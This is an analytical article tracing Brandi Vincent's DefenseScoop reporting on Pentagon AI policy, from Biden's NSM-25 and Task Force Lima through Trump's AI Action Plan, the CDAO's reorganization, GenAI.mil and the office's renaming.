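# Brandi Vincent's coverage of national security AI policy across the Biden and Trump administrations

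## Brandi Vincent's beat and the October 2024 memorandum on AI

Brandi Vincent is an American journalist who covers the Pentagon's use of new technology for DefenseScoop, a trade news site. Much of her work concerns artificial intelligence, particularly how Defense Department officials turn presidential orders about it into guidance, budgets and working groups. They had to do this when Joe Biden's administration wrote rules for military AI in 2023 and 2024, and again when Donald Trump's administration revoked or replaced those rules in 2025 and 2026.

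DefenseScoop's author page, *Brandi Vincent*, lists her as a senior reporter who covers disruptive technologies and the policies that go with them. She grew up in Louisiana, earned a master's in journalism at the University of Maryland, and worked at Nextgov, Snapchat and NBC before joining Scoop News Group, DefenseScoop's parent company. The Defence Media Awards named her Best New Journalist in 2024. Scoop News Group's executive editor, Billy Mitchell, oversees DefenseScoop and its sister sites, FedScoop and CyberScoop. DefenseScoop's natural readers are the people who run military technology programs and the companies that sell to them. Vincent's stories suit those readers because she quotes named officials at length and pays close attention to which office is responsible for which task.

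### The Pentagon's AI office and Biden's executive order

Vincent writes most often about the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which dates from 2022. According to *AI Transformation at the DOD*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, the office's job was to steer the Defense Department's digital transformation and adoption of AI. Radha Plumb took charge of it on April 9, 2024. Her CDAO biography lists her as a principal staff assistant to the deputy secretary of defense, so the office answered to the Pentagon's second-ranking official.

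The CDAO also oversaw Responsible AI, the Pentagon's name for the principles, tests and procedures meant to make AI systems lawful, reliable and governable. The department had adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOD Devotes Resources to Responsible Adoption of Generative AI* (2023). Vincent was covering the subject by June 2022, when she wrote a DefenseScoop story in which experts assessed the department's new strategy for putting those principles into practice.

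On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main act on AI, which Trump revoked on the day he returned to office. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covers fraud, discrimination and lost jobs as well as national security. It gave the Pentagon narrower tasks, which DefenseScoop's *Biden tasks Pentagon to carry out new AI pilot for cyber defense* (2023) describes. The department had 180 days to try using AI, including large language models (the systems behind chatbots), to find and fix weaknesses in government networks. It also owed the White House a report on its shortage of AI talent. White House officials had 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to prepare a national security memorandum on AI for the president. Biden issued the memorandum 90 days after that date.

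Vincent reported that autumn on Task Force Lima, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had created inside the CDAO in August 2023 to study generative AI. She interviewed its commander, Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, for DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*, published that November. Lugo told her that military units had submitted around 180 possible uses, and that some units already used the tools in their daily work. One project would let staff ask questions about the military's many personnel policies. Lugo had a core team of about 15 people and no authority to publish rules. His team had drafted interim guidance, but its classification kept it from circulating widely, and each service could set stricter limits. The Space Force had gone furthest, pausing its members' use of web-based tools such as ChatGPT.

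Vincent set Lugo's optimism beside a remark Hicks had made to reporters a week earlier. Hicks said that most commercial systems built on large language models were not yet mature enough to comply with the department's ethical principles, and compliance was a condition of operational use. That was the Pentagon's stated position in late 2023, but within a year the White House wanted commercial systems in service quickly.

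### What Biden asked of the Pentagon

On October 24, 2024, Biden issued the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which officials call NSM-25. Jon Harper, not Vincent, wrote DefenseScoop's launch-day story, *New White House directive prods DOD, intelligence agencies to move faster* (2024). The story's main theme is speed. Harper quoted Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who said the United States had the best "latent" AI capability in the world and risked wasting it. Sullivan wanted the military to put the most advanced systems to use "just after they're developed".

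The memorandum explains early on that recent progress in AI had happened mostly outside government, in companies that had the computing power and the engineers. The armed forces would therefore have to buy or borrow what they needed, under purchasing rules that favor firms with experienced contracting teams.

Biden's remedy had several stages:

- Within 30 days, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to set up a working group on buying AI for national security systems, the computer systems that serve intelligence, military command and weapons.
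- Within 210 days, that group was to send written proposals to the council that maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. The proposals were to speed up purchases, open competitions to newcomers, and supply objective measures of a system's safety and security.
- The council then had only to "consider proposing" amendments.

Even on schedule, then, a company trying to sell a model to the Pentagon would have seen no new rule for a long while.

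The memorandum gave the Pentagon and other departments 180 days to issue or update guidance to their components on AI governance and risk. They were to review the guidance every year and publish it as far as secrecy allowed. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute would test new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) for dangers to the public, with the developers' consent. Each agency, including the Pentagon, would decide whether a model was fit for the national security job it had in mind.

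### The companion framework

A second document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set the detailed limits and prohibited nine uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an immigrant's status. They also could not remove human involvement from steps critical to a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

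Several of the nine prohibitions are closer to conditions than to bans. For example, an agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only if it had tested the system rigorously and if trained people oversaw the estimates.

The second tier covered high-impact uses, which were allowed under safeguards. A use was high-impact if the AI's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, rights or safety. Examples included labeling someone a suspected terrorist and identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military action. Before such a use, an agency had to write down the purpose, the expected benefit and the ways the system could fail. It also had to test the system in realistic conditions, train the operators, guard against overreliance, and keep monitoring the system afterward. If the benefits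 did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of these steps for up to a year, with renewals allowed, after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights, do exceptionally grave damage to national security, or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to the national security adviser within three days, and the Pentagon had to publish the yearly total.

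Specialists who commented for Just Security, a law and policy site, liked the idea better than the wording. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that works on civil liberties, considered most of the prohibitions very narrow. An agency barred from targeting someone "solely" for their speech can usually cite another factor. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who had advised Biden's National Security Council, noted that the memorandum required reports to the president and his adviser but none to Congress. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science official, was more hopeful about the framework than about the memorandum, because officials could update the framework more easily as the technology changed. Patel's and Deeks's complaint about oversight seems more important, because the agency that wanted a system would assess it, approve it and, if necessary, exempt it from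 the rules, and outsiders would learn little more than how many exemptions it had granted.

### Sixty-six actions

*How DOD will help agencies comply with the White House’s new rules* (2024), Vincent's main story on NSM-25, appeared in DefenseScoop a week after the launch. For it, she interviewed John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy for policy, at a Responsible AI forum on October 29. That morning, Turner had helped lead the Pentagon's kickoff meeting on the memorandum with the office of the under secretary of defense for policy. He counted 66 separate actions across the memorandum, the framework and a classified annex. Outsiders cannot check the count because part of the list is secret, but it gives a sense of how much work the memorandum requires. The launch-day coverage did not include this information.

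She also found that the Pentagon was helping to shape the rules it would have to follow. Matthew Johnson, the CDAO's Responsible AI chief, was helping to lead a government-wide group that was defining minimum risk practices for federal agencies. His team had built a toolkit that links each of the Pentagon's ethical principles to particular technical resources at each stage of a model's life. A developer who works through it ends up with a body of evidence to show the official who must approve the system. The CDAO later confirmed this work in its CDAO's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024), which describes a version of the toolkit tailored for other agencies. (M-24-10 is the parallel set of AI rules for uses outside national security systems.)

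Turner was less clear about weapons. He confirmed to Vincent that the Pentagon would revisit DoD Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy in weapon systems, to make sure that it complied with the new rules. He described lethal autonomous weapons as a small category "underneath that umbrella" of high-impact AI. The framework's text, however, leaves AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to the directive. In a further statement a week later, which DefenseScoop added to the story on November 5, Turner said that approval processes under the directive were already "well positioned" to incorporate the minimum practices. This suggested that little would need to change, although his first answer had seemed to leave the outcome of the review open.

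Turner also told Vincent that the memorandum had brought leadership attention and put resources for AI in a much stronger position. He was describing his own program, and the story cites no outside source to test the claim. Defense Department and industry leaders quoted in Defense News' *US needs more AI investment, not just guardrails, defense experts say* (2024) were less satisfied. They called the guidance a solid framework but wanted more money for the underlying infrastructure. Roll Call's *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024) said agencies would have to hire experts and get them security clearances while competing with private companies that were spending heavily on the same people.

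### The deadlines and the change of president

Counted from October 24, 2024, the Pentagon's main tasks fell due on these dates.

| Task | Time allowed | Due | President in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the procurement working group | 30 days | November 23, 2024 | Biden |
| Form a coordination group of chief AI officers, with the Pentagon's as co-chair | 45 days | December 8, 2024 | Biden |
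| Issue updated guidance on AI governance and risk | 180 days | April 22, 2025 | Trump |
| Propose changes to acquisition rules | 210 days | May 22, 2025 | Trump |
| Report to the president on all tasks | 270 days | July 21, 2025 | Trump |

Biden's officials had 88 days before Trump took office, enough time to form committees but do little else. The guidance and the acquisition proposals, which would have changed how the Pentagon bought and used AI, passed to the Trump administration. In her comments for Just Security, written before the election, Patel warned that nobody could be certain the documents would stay in force under a new president.

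There is little public evidence of whether the Pentagon met the deadlines. In its late 2024 compliance statement, the closest thing to a progress report, the CDAO said it was "developing" department-wide guidance on the minimum practices in NSM-25. It also reported no waivers, though this referred to the practices in M-24-10, not those in NSM-25. The statement does not mention the procurement working group. It is unclear what became of the guidance and the acquisition proposals under Trump. According to a summary on Mondaq, a Trump memorandum rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026.

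### From Task Force Lima to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

The day after Biden issued NSM-25, Vincent was pressing the Pentagon about Task Force Lima, which was nearing the end of its 18 months. In DefenseScoop's *Questions on DOD’s plans for generative AI swirl* (2024), she reported that since August several spokespeople had neither granted her requests to interview Lugo or a colleague nor directly answered questions about the team's final report. That Friday, a spokesperson referred to the new memorandum in a written reply, saying that the CDAO was reviewing the task force's findings so that the department's pilots and investments would fit the White House's approach, and that details would follow before the end of the year.

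On December 11, Plumb announced that the task force would close and that an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell would carry out its recommendations. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) describes widespread opportunities to use generative AI in both operations and administration. It also lists invented answers, security vulnerabilities, poor explainability and immature testing methods as reasons not to use the technology for some tasks. The task force found that even the most advanced pilots lacked sufficient computing power. It recommended more pilots with embedded testers, licenses for frontier models, and faster security approvals.

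The Pentagon set aside $100 million from its research budgets for fiscal 2024 and 2025. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* broke the sum down:

- $35 million for four pilots with frontier models, run in 90-day increments with combatant commands and other Pentagon organizations;
- $40 million for small-business contracts;
- $20 million for computing power and digital "sandboxes" in which developers could experiment;
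- $5 million for quick trials with users.

The CDAO would run the cell with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley. The planned uses included command and control, cyber operations, autonomous systems, and administrative work such as finance and human resources. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI ‘cell’ with $100M for pilots, experiments* (2024) gave the same $100 million total.

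At the briefing, Plumb argued that safeguards would speed up adoption, saying "better brakes make faster trains". She told reporters that responsible AI means a model does what its users want and doesn't do what they don't want. The Pentagon already asks that of its weapons and hardware. A team needs to measure a model's reliability to know when the model is ready to deploy. Otherwise, the team must either wait or risk deploying it too soon.

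The argument is plausible and answers Hicks's 2023 objection that commercial models fall short of the department's principles, because the Pentagon could test and adjust them until they pass. But in December 2024 this was still a forecast. The pilots were only about to start, and Plumb would not say when any tool would be ready because that depended on how each one did in testing. She made the case for speed with responsibility again in *DIU and CDAO* (Beck and Plumb, 2025), an article written with Doug Beck, the innovation unit's director, and published on January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration. The cell continued after she left. Its official page, the CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, now uses the Trump administration's name for the department and still gives the task force's list of uses as the basis for its pilots.

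## The 2025 repeal of Biden's AI order and the AI Action Plan

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, which canceled a long list of Biden's actions. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the federal code, lists the AI revocation as section 2(ggg) of the later order.

The repeal had little direct effect on the Pentagon. The deadline for the department's cyber defense pilot had passed in April 2024, and agencies had finished much of the order's other work. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said in IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* that the finished items would likely stay in place unless agencies replaced them.

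Trump dealt with that leftover work three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He told three advisers, including the national security adviser, to review all the actions agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that might obstruct American "AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as appropriate. Until they finished, they were to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan.

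The law firm Wiley noted in *Trump Administration Issues New AI Executive Order* (2025) that the review had to begin immediately but had no strict deadline for decisions. The order did require the plan by July 22, and it gave the White House budget office until March 24 to revise M-24-10, Biden's rules for AI outside national security systems.

### The status of NSM-25 during 2025

Neither order canceled NSM-25. The January 20 order told the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to cancel, but Trump did not formally cancel NSM-25 until June 5, 2026.

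That January, Shaw (2025) had set out the options in *The National Security Memo on AI*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI. A president can cancel a predecessor's memorandum without Congress by issuing a new memorandum or an executive order, or can informally tell agencies to stop carrying out parts of it. Shaw expected the provisions on bias and discrimination to go first, but thought those on testing and risk might survive because they impose no requirements on private companies.

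Whether the review under Executive Order 14179 reached NSM-25, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), depends on how one reads the order. The review covered all actions taken under Executive Order 14110, and Biden wrote in the first section of NSM-25 that it fulfilled one of that order's directives, so Trump's advisers could examine it. But the remedy applied to "agency actions", and a presidential memorandum isn't one. On that reading, the defense secretary could withdraw guidance his staff had written under NSM-25, but not NSM-25 itself. The instruction about exemptions may have mattered more in practice, since the framework already allowed waivers of its safeguards.

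So the Pentagon was formally subject to Biden's prohibitions and testing requirements for all of 2025, and his deadlines still applied. The Pentagon's report to the president was due two days before Trump released his own plan. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* said NSM-25 had governed national security AI since 2024. That is legally correct, but it doesn't show that anyone was enforcing the rules. Officials may have received the kind of quiet instruction that Shaw described, but the public record doesn't show whether they did.

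By July 2025 the budget office had loosened Biden's rules for ordinary government systems, such as a chatbot that answers personnel questions. Biden's stricter rules for intelligence and weapons-related systems remained in place for almost another year, even though this was the area where Trump's officials most wanted speed.

### Vincent's story on the AI Action Plan

Vincent covered the AI Action Plan on the day of its release in DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025), with reporting from Madison Alder of FedScoop. She mentioned the January repeal in half a sentence, saying Trump had rescinded "a Biden administration AI mandate". Neither her article nor the written summary of the January order in FedScoop's *Trump orders review of Biden admin’s AI work* mentioned NSM-25, so a reader of either could easily have concluded that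 all of Biden's military AI rules were gone.

Most of Vincent's story covers the defense provisions, which come from a short section on the Defense Department. She reported all five of the section's recommendations. AGORA's archived copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduces the section in full.

Vincent led with the AI and Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground, a "new test range" where the Pentagon would test AI and autonomous machines. The plan describes only one step, which is to work out the technical, geographic, security and resource requirements. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'*, published the same day, described the project as less clearly defined. "Virtual" suggests a simulation, but a simulation would give the Pentagon little reason to study geography. Breaking Defense asked the White House about this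 and got no immediate answer.

The second provision concerns workflows, the steps an organization follows to do a job. The Pentagon would develop a streamlined way to classify and evaluate the workflows in its main functions, then list the ones to automate first. These could include war planning as well as paperwork, because the plan covers "operational and enabling functions". Vincent reported the list but left out the stronger sentence that follows it, which says that once the department has automated a workflow successfully, it should "strive to permanently transition" to the AI version as quickly as practicable. The plan gives no test of success and no procedure for going back if the AI version later performs badly.

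The third would give the Pentagon priority access to computing in a national emergency. The department would sign agreements in advance with the commercial cloud companies that own much of the hardware that runs advanced AI, so that it could count on that hardware in a major conflict. Vincent quoted nearly all of this passage. The plan does not specify which other customers would give up capacity or what the Pentagon would pay for priority.

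Under the last two, the department would identify the AI skills its workforce needs and set up programs to teach them, and it would turn the Senior Military Colleges into hubs of AI research and teaching. These colleges, which include the Citadel and the Virginia Military Institute, have cadet corps and mostly undergraduate students. Vincent named them correctly, while Breaking Defense called them "war colleges", which are schools for experienced officers.

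Vincent's verbs were sometimes too strong, though. She wrote that the plan "directs" the Pentagon to develop the workflow process and that personnel "are additionally told" to prioritize the computing agreements. Breaking Defense explained that the plan is not an executive order and only recommends actions. Its defense section also contains no deadlines or money. Lisbeth Perez of MeriTalk pointed to separate money in the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget, which for the first time had a dedicated line for autonomy and AI, worth $13.4 billion.

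Vincent ended by observing that the guidance does not explicitly name the CDAO as responsible for any of the new tasks. The plan's text confirms this, and the observation is useful because other recommendations in the plan do name particular offices. The plan assigns DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, a program to lead, and it repeatedly names the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute.

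The five defense recommendations give no office inside the Pentagon a job and leave that choice to the department, so it would be a mistake to read too much into the CDAO's omission. In her July story, Vincent neither suggests a reason for the omission nor predicts that the Pentagon would move the CDAO within its hierarchy the following month. The Pentagon itself later gave the office a leading role. In written testimony to Congress in May 2026, the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley (2026), described a January strategy for how the CDAO would integrate AI across combat, intelligence and administration.

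### The recommendations outside the defense section

Breaking Defense counted about 19 recommendations involving the Pentagon, of which the five in the defense section dealt with its internal workings. Justin Curl's index of the plan by agency lists 16. A count from the plan's text comes to 17 if it includes the program for DARPA, so the figure depends on which tasks are treated as the Pentagon's. Vincent's story covered less than a third of the recommendations by any of these counts.

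All three news accounts described the proving ground, the workflows, the computing agreements and the colleges. They differed on other points:

| Point | DefenseScoop | Breaking Defense | MeriTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent switch to AI after a workflow is automated | No | No | Yes |
| DARPA research program | No | Yes | Yes |
| Further work on Responsible AI | No | Yes | No |
| Standards for high-security data centers | No | Yes | No |
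| Export controls | No | Yes | Yes |
| Absence of the CDAO | Yes | No | No |

The most important gap for readers of Vincent's earlier reporting is Responsible AI. White House officials recommended that the Pentagon "continue to refine" its Responsible AI and generative AI frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits, including the toolkit Matthew Johnson's team was building when she wrote about it in October 2024. Breaking Defense noted that the program had survived Trump's repeals and apparently won White House approval.

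The approval was narrow. The recommendation appears in a section on protecting AI systems from malicious inputs, such as training data that an enemy has tampered with. That section covers reliability and security but not lawfulness or human control, which are also part of Responsible AI.

The plan also gives evaluation more weight than the DefenseScoop story suggests. CAISI would publish guidelines to help agencies test AI systems for their own missions, and would work with developers to check frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. NSM-25 divided the work similarly. But the recommendations include nothing like the prohibitions and required safeguards in Biden's framework.

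DARPA's program would study how models work, how to control them and how to make them withstand attack. According to the plan, advanced AI is hard to use where lives are at stake because experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". The Pentagon would also help write standards for data centers secure enough to resist the most capable foreign governments.

Vincent had to be selective in a same-day story, and she sensibly chose the section written for her readers' department, but that choice made the plan look more purely about adopting AI than it was. Her only source besides the document was an unnamed senior White House official, who told reporters that the administration had received more than 10,000 responses to its request for public comment. No Pentagon official explained how the department would carry out the recommendations, the way John Turner had for NSM-25.

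### What became of the provisions

The broadest check is the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which sorted the plan's 103 recommendations by their status on August 27, 2026. The administration had completed a public output for seven, partly carried out 54, and was still working on nine. The status of the other 33 couldn't be determined from public information. The audit doesn't discuss the proving ground or the Senior Military Colleges. For national security, it found the strongest evidence in CAISI's evaluations and two presidential memoranda, but the memoranda are weak evidence of progress because they are mostly instructions to do more work.

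The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June order that replaced NSM-25, suggests that the proving ground had not got far. Nearly 11 months after the plan came out, Trump was still telling officials to draw up a roadmap for advanced computing that should include "the establishment of an AI test range". The roadmap was due on September 3, 2026, and the range depended on funding from Congress. Trump didn't mention the proving ground, so the range may have been a separate and wider project that also served the intelligence agencies.

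It is unclear whether officials ever drew up the priority list, but the workflow idea has a clearer successor. In January 2026 the Pentagon, as the Department of War, announced Enterprise Agents, a project to develop AI agents that would "transform enterprise workflows". It was part of a group of projects whose first demonstrations were due in July 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department missed that deadline and made no statement about the projects' status.

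The January announcement promised a major expansion of the Pentagon's AI computing, and the June roadmap was meant to secure enough computing for all national security agencies. More capacity would reduce the need for emergency priority but wouldn't guarantee it, and NSPM-11 doesn't mention contracts that would. NSPM-11 orders an AI curriculum for national security staff, due on October 3, 2026, but doesn't give the Senior Military Colleges a part in it.

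Progress on evaluating AI was uneven. The Wilson Center credited CAISI with publishing tests of several Chinese models, but found no public evidence of how agencies used the results when buying AI. It also found a first draft of government guidance on threats to AI data centers. Kane and Chaudhry argued that the Pentagon's testing capacity had not kept up with its adoption of AI. The January strategy had created a board that could waive testing requirements not set by law, and had required the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. Congress's defense act for fiscal 2026, however, required a steering committee of senior officials to write Pentagon policy on evaluating AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

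The most visible change came from a White House recommendation that every agency give frontier language models to all employees whose work could benefit. Vincent's story had left it out because it applied to the whole government. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its internal portal for commercial models, and by June 2026 it reported more than 1.5 million active users, according to GovCIO's *One Year Later* (2026). Stanley put the department's potential users at over three million. Those figures fit the finding in Rogelberg's *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026) that adoption was still below half.

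## How the Pentagon's AI office was reorganized and renamed

The CDAO had been losing leaders for months when the AI Action Plan came out without mentioning the office. In May 2025, Vincent reported an "exodus" of senior and technical staff in DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*. Several current and former officials described the departures to her on condition of anonymity, and one said the office was "clearly in crisis".

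Vincent had firmer evidence for the departures. She named five leaders whose exits also appeared in social media posts and public reports, including Garrett Berntsen, who had run mission analytics, and Jennifer Hay, who had led the Defense Digital Service, one of the teams that had merged to form the CDAO. She relied on the anonymous officials for the reasons. They said that some people had left because of the Trump administration's workforce cuts and others by choice. They also said that Trump's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, had been calling current and former staff for their views on the office's leadership. The Pentagon didn't tell Vincent how many people had taken its offers to leave, so it is unknown how many left in total.

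Vincent also reported, in DefenseScoop's *Longtime CDAO deputy Margie Palmieri poised to depart defense AI hub*, that Palmieri would leave in August. She had been deputy chief since 2022 and had run the office during the change of administration. The CDAO also abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*. An unnamed CDAO official said the effect on the mission was minimal because every directorate had its own technical staff, but declined to say where the employees and the money had gone.

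### The move to research and engineering

On August 14, 2025, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to him, under Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Vincent broke the news the next day in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*. An anonymous source gave her Feinberg's memo, and a defense official confirmed it by email. The CDAO (2025) announced the move on August 20.

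Feinberg gave Michael 60 days to write an AI strategy for the whole department and 120 days to recommend what to do with Advana and the Maven Smart System, two widely used data platforms that the CDAO ran. Michael also had to propose changes to the CDAO's charter. Vincent reported a 120-day deadline for those changes, while Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* (2025) reported three months. Feinberg wrote that the reorganization would tie AI research more closely to deployment and carry out the AI Action Plan.

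On paper, the CDAO kept its legal responsibilities, but its chief no longer reported to the deputy secretary, who traditionally runs the department day to day. Disputes that the chief could once take straight to the deputy secretary now had to go through Michael. This could weaken the office's influence over the Army, Navy and Air Force, which have their own AI programs and may find an under secretary's request easier to resist than one backed by the deputy secretary. The office now answered to one under secretary, although Breaking Defense noted that it combined powers over policy, research and procurement, which normally belong to three.

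Radha Plumb, who had led the CDAO until January, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, argued in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) that the move would also put the office's tools and policies through the ordinary budget and administrative process, which had held AI back before. Their best example was a command-and-control program that the CDAO had led while reporting to the deputy secretary. The program produced a basic working version in 18 months and was in use around the world six months later. Plumb was defending an arrangement she had helped run, but other critics made similar points. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had headed one of the CDAO's predecessors, told Breaking Defense that the military would conclude AI wasn't a priority.

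The Defense Innovation Unit's history supports the critics. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called the move "an effective demotion" and compared the office with the unit, which had once reported to the same under secretary. Senior officials reportedly said this arrangement had "impeded its influence", and Congress ordered the unit's director to report directly to the defense secretary instead.

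One argument for the move is that reporting to the deputy secretary hadn't made the CDAO's authority clear. The DoD Inspector General found in November 2024 that late founding documents had left the office's roles poorly defined for the rest of the department. Another is that the CDAO was one of several offices with overlapping missions. In a further overhaul, described in the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth grouped it with the Defense Innovation Unit, DARPA and others under Michael. Mike Brown, a former director of the innovation unit, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the number of such offices had become confusing and that the new design looked rational.

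### Michael's plan for commercial models

Michael explained what he wanted from the CDAO at a roundtable with reporters on December 8, 2025. Vincent's story that day, *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale* (2025), quotes him by name throughout. He said that within days or weeks the Pentagon would start giving commercial AI models to "some portion, if not all" of its three million users, at different levels of classification, and that people would learn to use the tools once they had them.

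He divided the uses into three groups. The first was office work, where the Pentagon would use AI for efficiency as any large organization might. The second was intelligence, because satellites and other sources collect more material than analysts can examine. The third was warfighting, for which he listed logistics, planning, modeling and simulation but not weapons.

Michael reasoned that the market had changed since the CDAO was created. Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google were now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, so he thought the office should work closely with them and quickly deliver versions of their models suited to military tasks. It would also provide training and send engineers to work alongside users. He didn't explain how the office's existing contracts with the four companies fit into the plan.

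The plan needed skilled staff, and Michael admitted that he had to "rebuild talent". He described a "recruiting binge", with time set aside on "recruiting Tuesdays" to contact and interview candidates. Vincent linked the shortage to Trump's cuts to the federal workforce. Michael gave her a different explanation, which she reported in *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (DefenseScoop, December 17, 2025). He said good engineers had left because the office wasn't turning its work into usable capabilities, and that high pay in private industry made them hard to replace. But he had joined the Pentagon only on May 20, after many of the departures, and said he knew the office's earlier history only from the outside. The officials Vincent interviewed in May had mentioned both cuts and voluntary exits, so both explanations may be partly right.

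On December 17, Vincent reported that Douglas Matty, who had taken over the CDAO in April, was leaving to work on Golden Dome, Trump's missile defense project, and that his deputy, Andrew Mapes, would fill in. By May 2026, Cameron Stanley was in charge. Counting Palmieri's time as acting chief, four people had led the office in the 16 months after Plumb left.

### What GenAI.mil delivered

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil the same week as Michael's roundtable, with Google's Gemini as its first model. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) covers a speech in which Michael said the portal had grown from about 80,000 users in December, its launch month, to 1.5 million in June 2026. The growth is impressive, even though the December figure covers only about three weeks.

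The figures count users but don't measure the quality of the work. Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours to write, which he said AI could draft in five (Fortune, 2026). That is one official's estimate, and drafting speed has little bearing on whether the report is accurate.

Still, the launch counts against the prediction that Michael's directorate would treat AI as a research project. Less than four months after the move, the Pentagon was giving a commercial chatbot to much of its workforce, one of the things Plumb and Horowitz had wanted. Their concern about military operations centers is harder to test with public information.

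In December, officials had said that models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic would soon join Gemini. Almost nine months later, on August 31, 2026, Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had been added. Anthropic's Claude was missing because the company and the Pentagon had a dispute over limits on military use.

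The department announced the additions in press releases, so the central facts don't depend on Vincent's unnamed sources. One source, who asked to be identified as a War Department official, said having several suppliers would keep the department from depending on any one company. Another, a person familiar with OpenAI's work, described using the new tool for repetitive jobs such as filling out travel forms.

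Both models were cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest authorization for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon intended its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. This covers most of Michael's first group of uses and some of his third, but much military intelligence is classified, and neither model was cleared to handle it. The Pentagon had announced separate agreements for classified networks with eight companies in May.

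### The Super Intelligence Office

In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) on November 13, with a new logo and a website at SI.mil. Stanley said in the announcement, reproduced in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), that the department had "moved beyond experimental prototypes".

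The order mainly changed terminology. Vincent explained in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026), published on November 24, that existing AI regulations stay the same unless Congress acts. She added that the new name doesn't mark a technical milestone, because researchers normally use "artificial superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that exceed human abilities. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts considered the term more aspirational than accurate.

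Vincent was more interested in what had disappeared from the website. Its leadership page now listed only Stanley and Mapes, whereas earlier versions had named other officials and their positions. For comparison, she linked to the CDAO's February 2025 organization chart, which shows the deputies and the directors beneath them. The number of leadership roles on the site had begun to shrink well before the office was renamed, and Vincent had already noted the decline in her May 2025 story.

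Vincent then asked who was running the Maven Smart System, and the Pentagon wouldn't tell her. Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in images and video. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders follow a battle and direct their forces. Its use grew quickly during 2026, after Pentagon leaders ordered officials to make it a program of record, an established program with a regular place in the budget. An error in the system, or a poor decision about how to use it, could directly affect military operations.

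The main points in the November story have very different levels of support:

| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| The website names only two leaders | The public website |
| Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directs the Maven program | One anonymous source |
| Several other senior posts are empty | The same anonymous source |
| The name of Maven's current director | No answer from the Pentagon |
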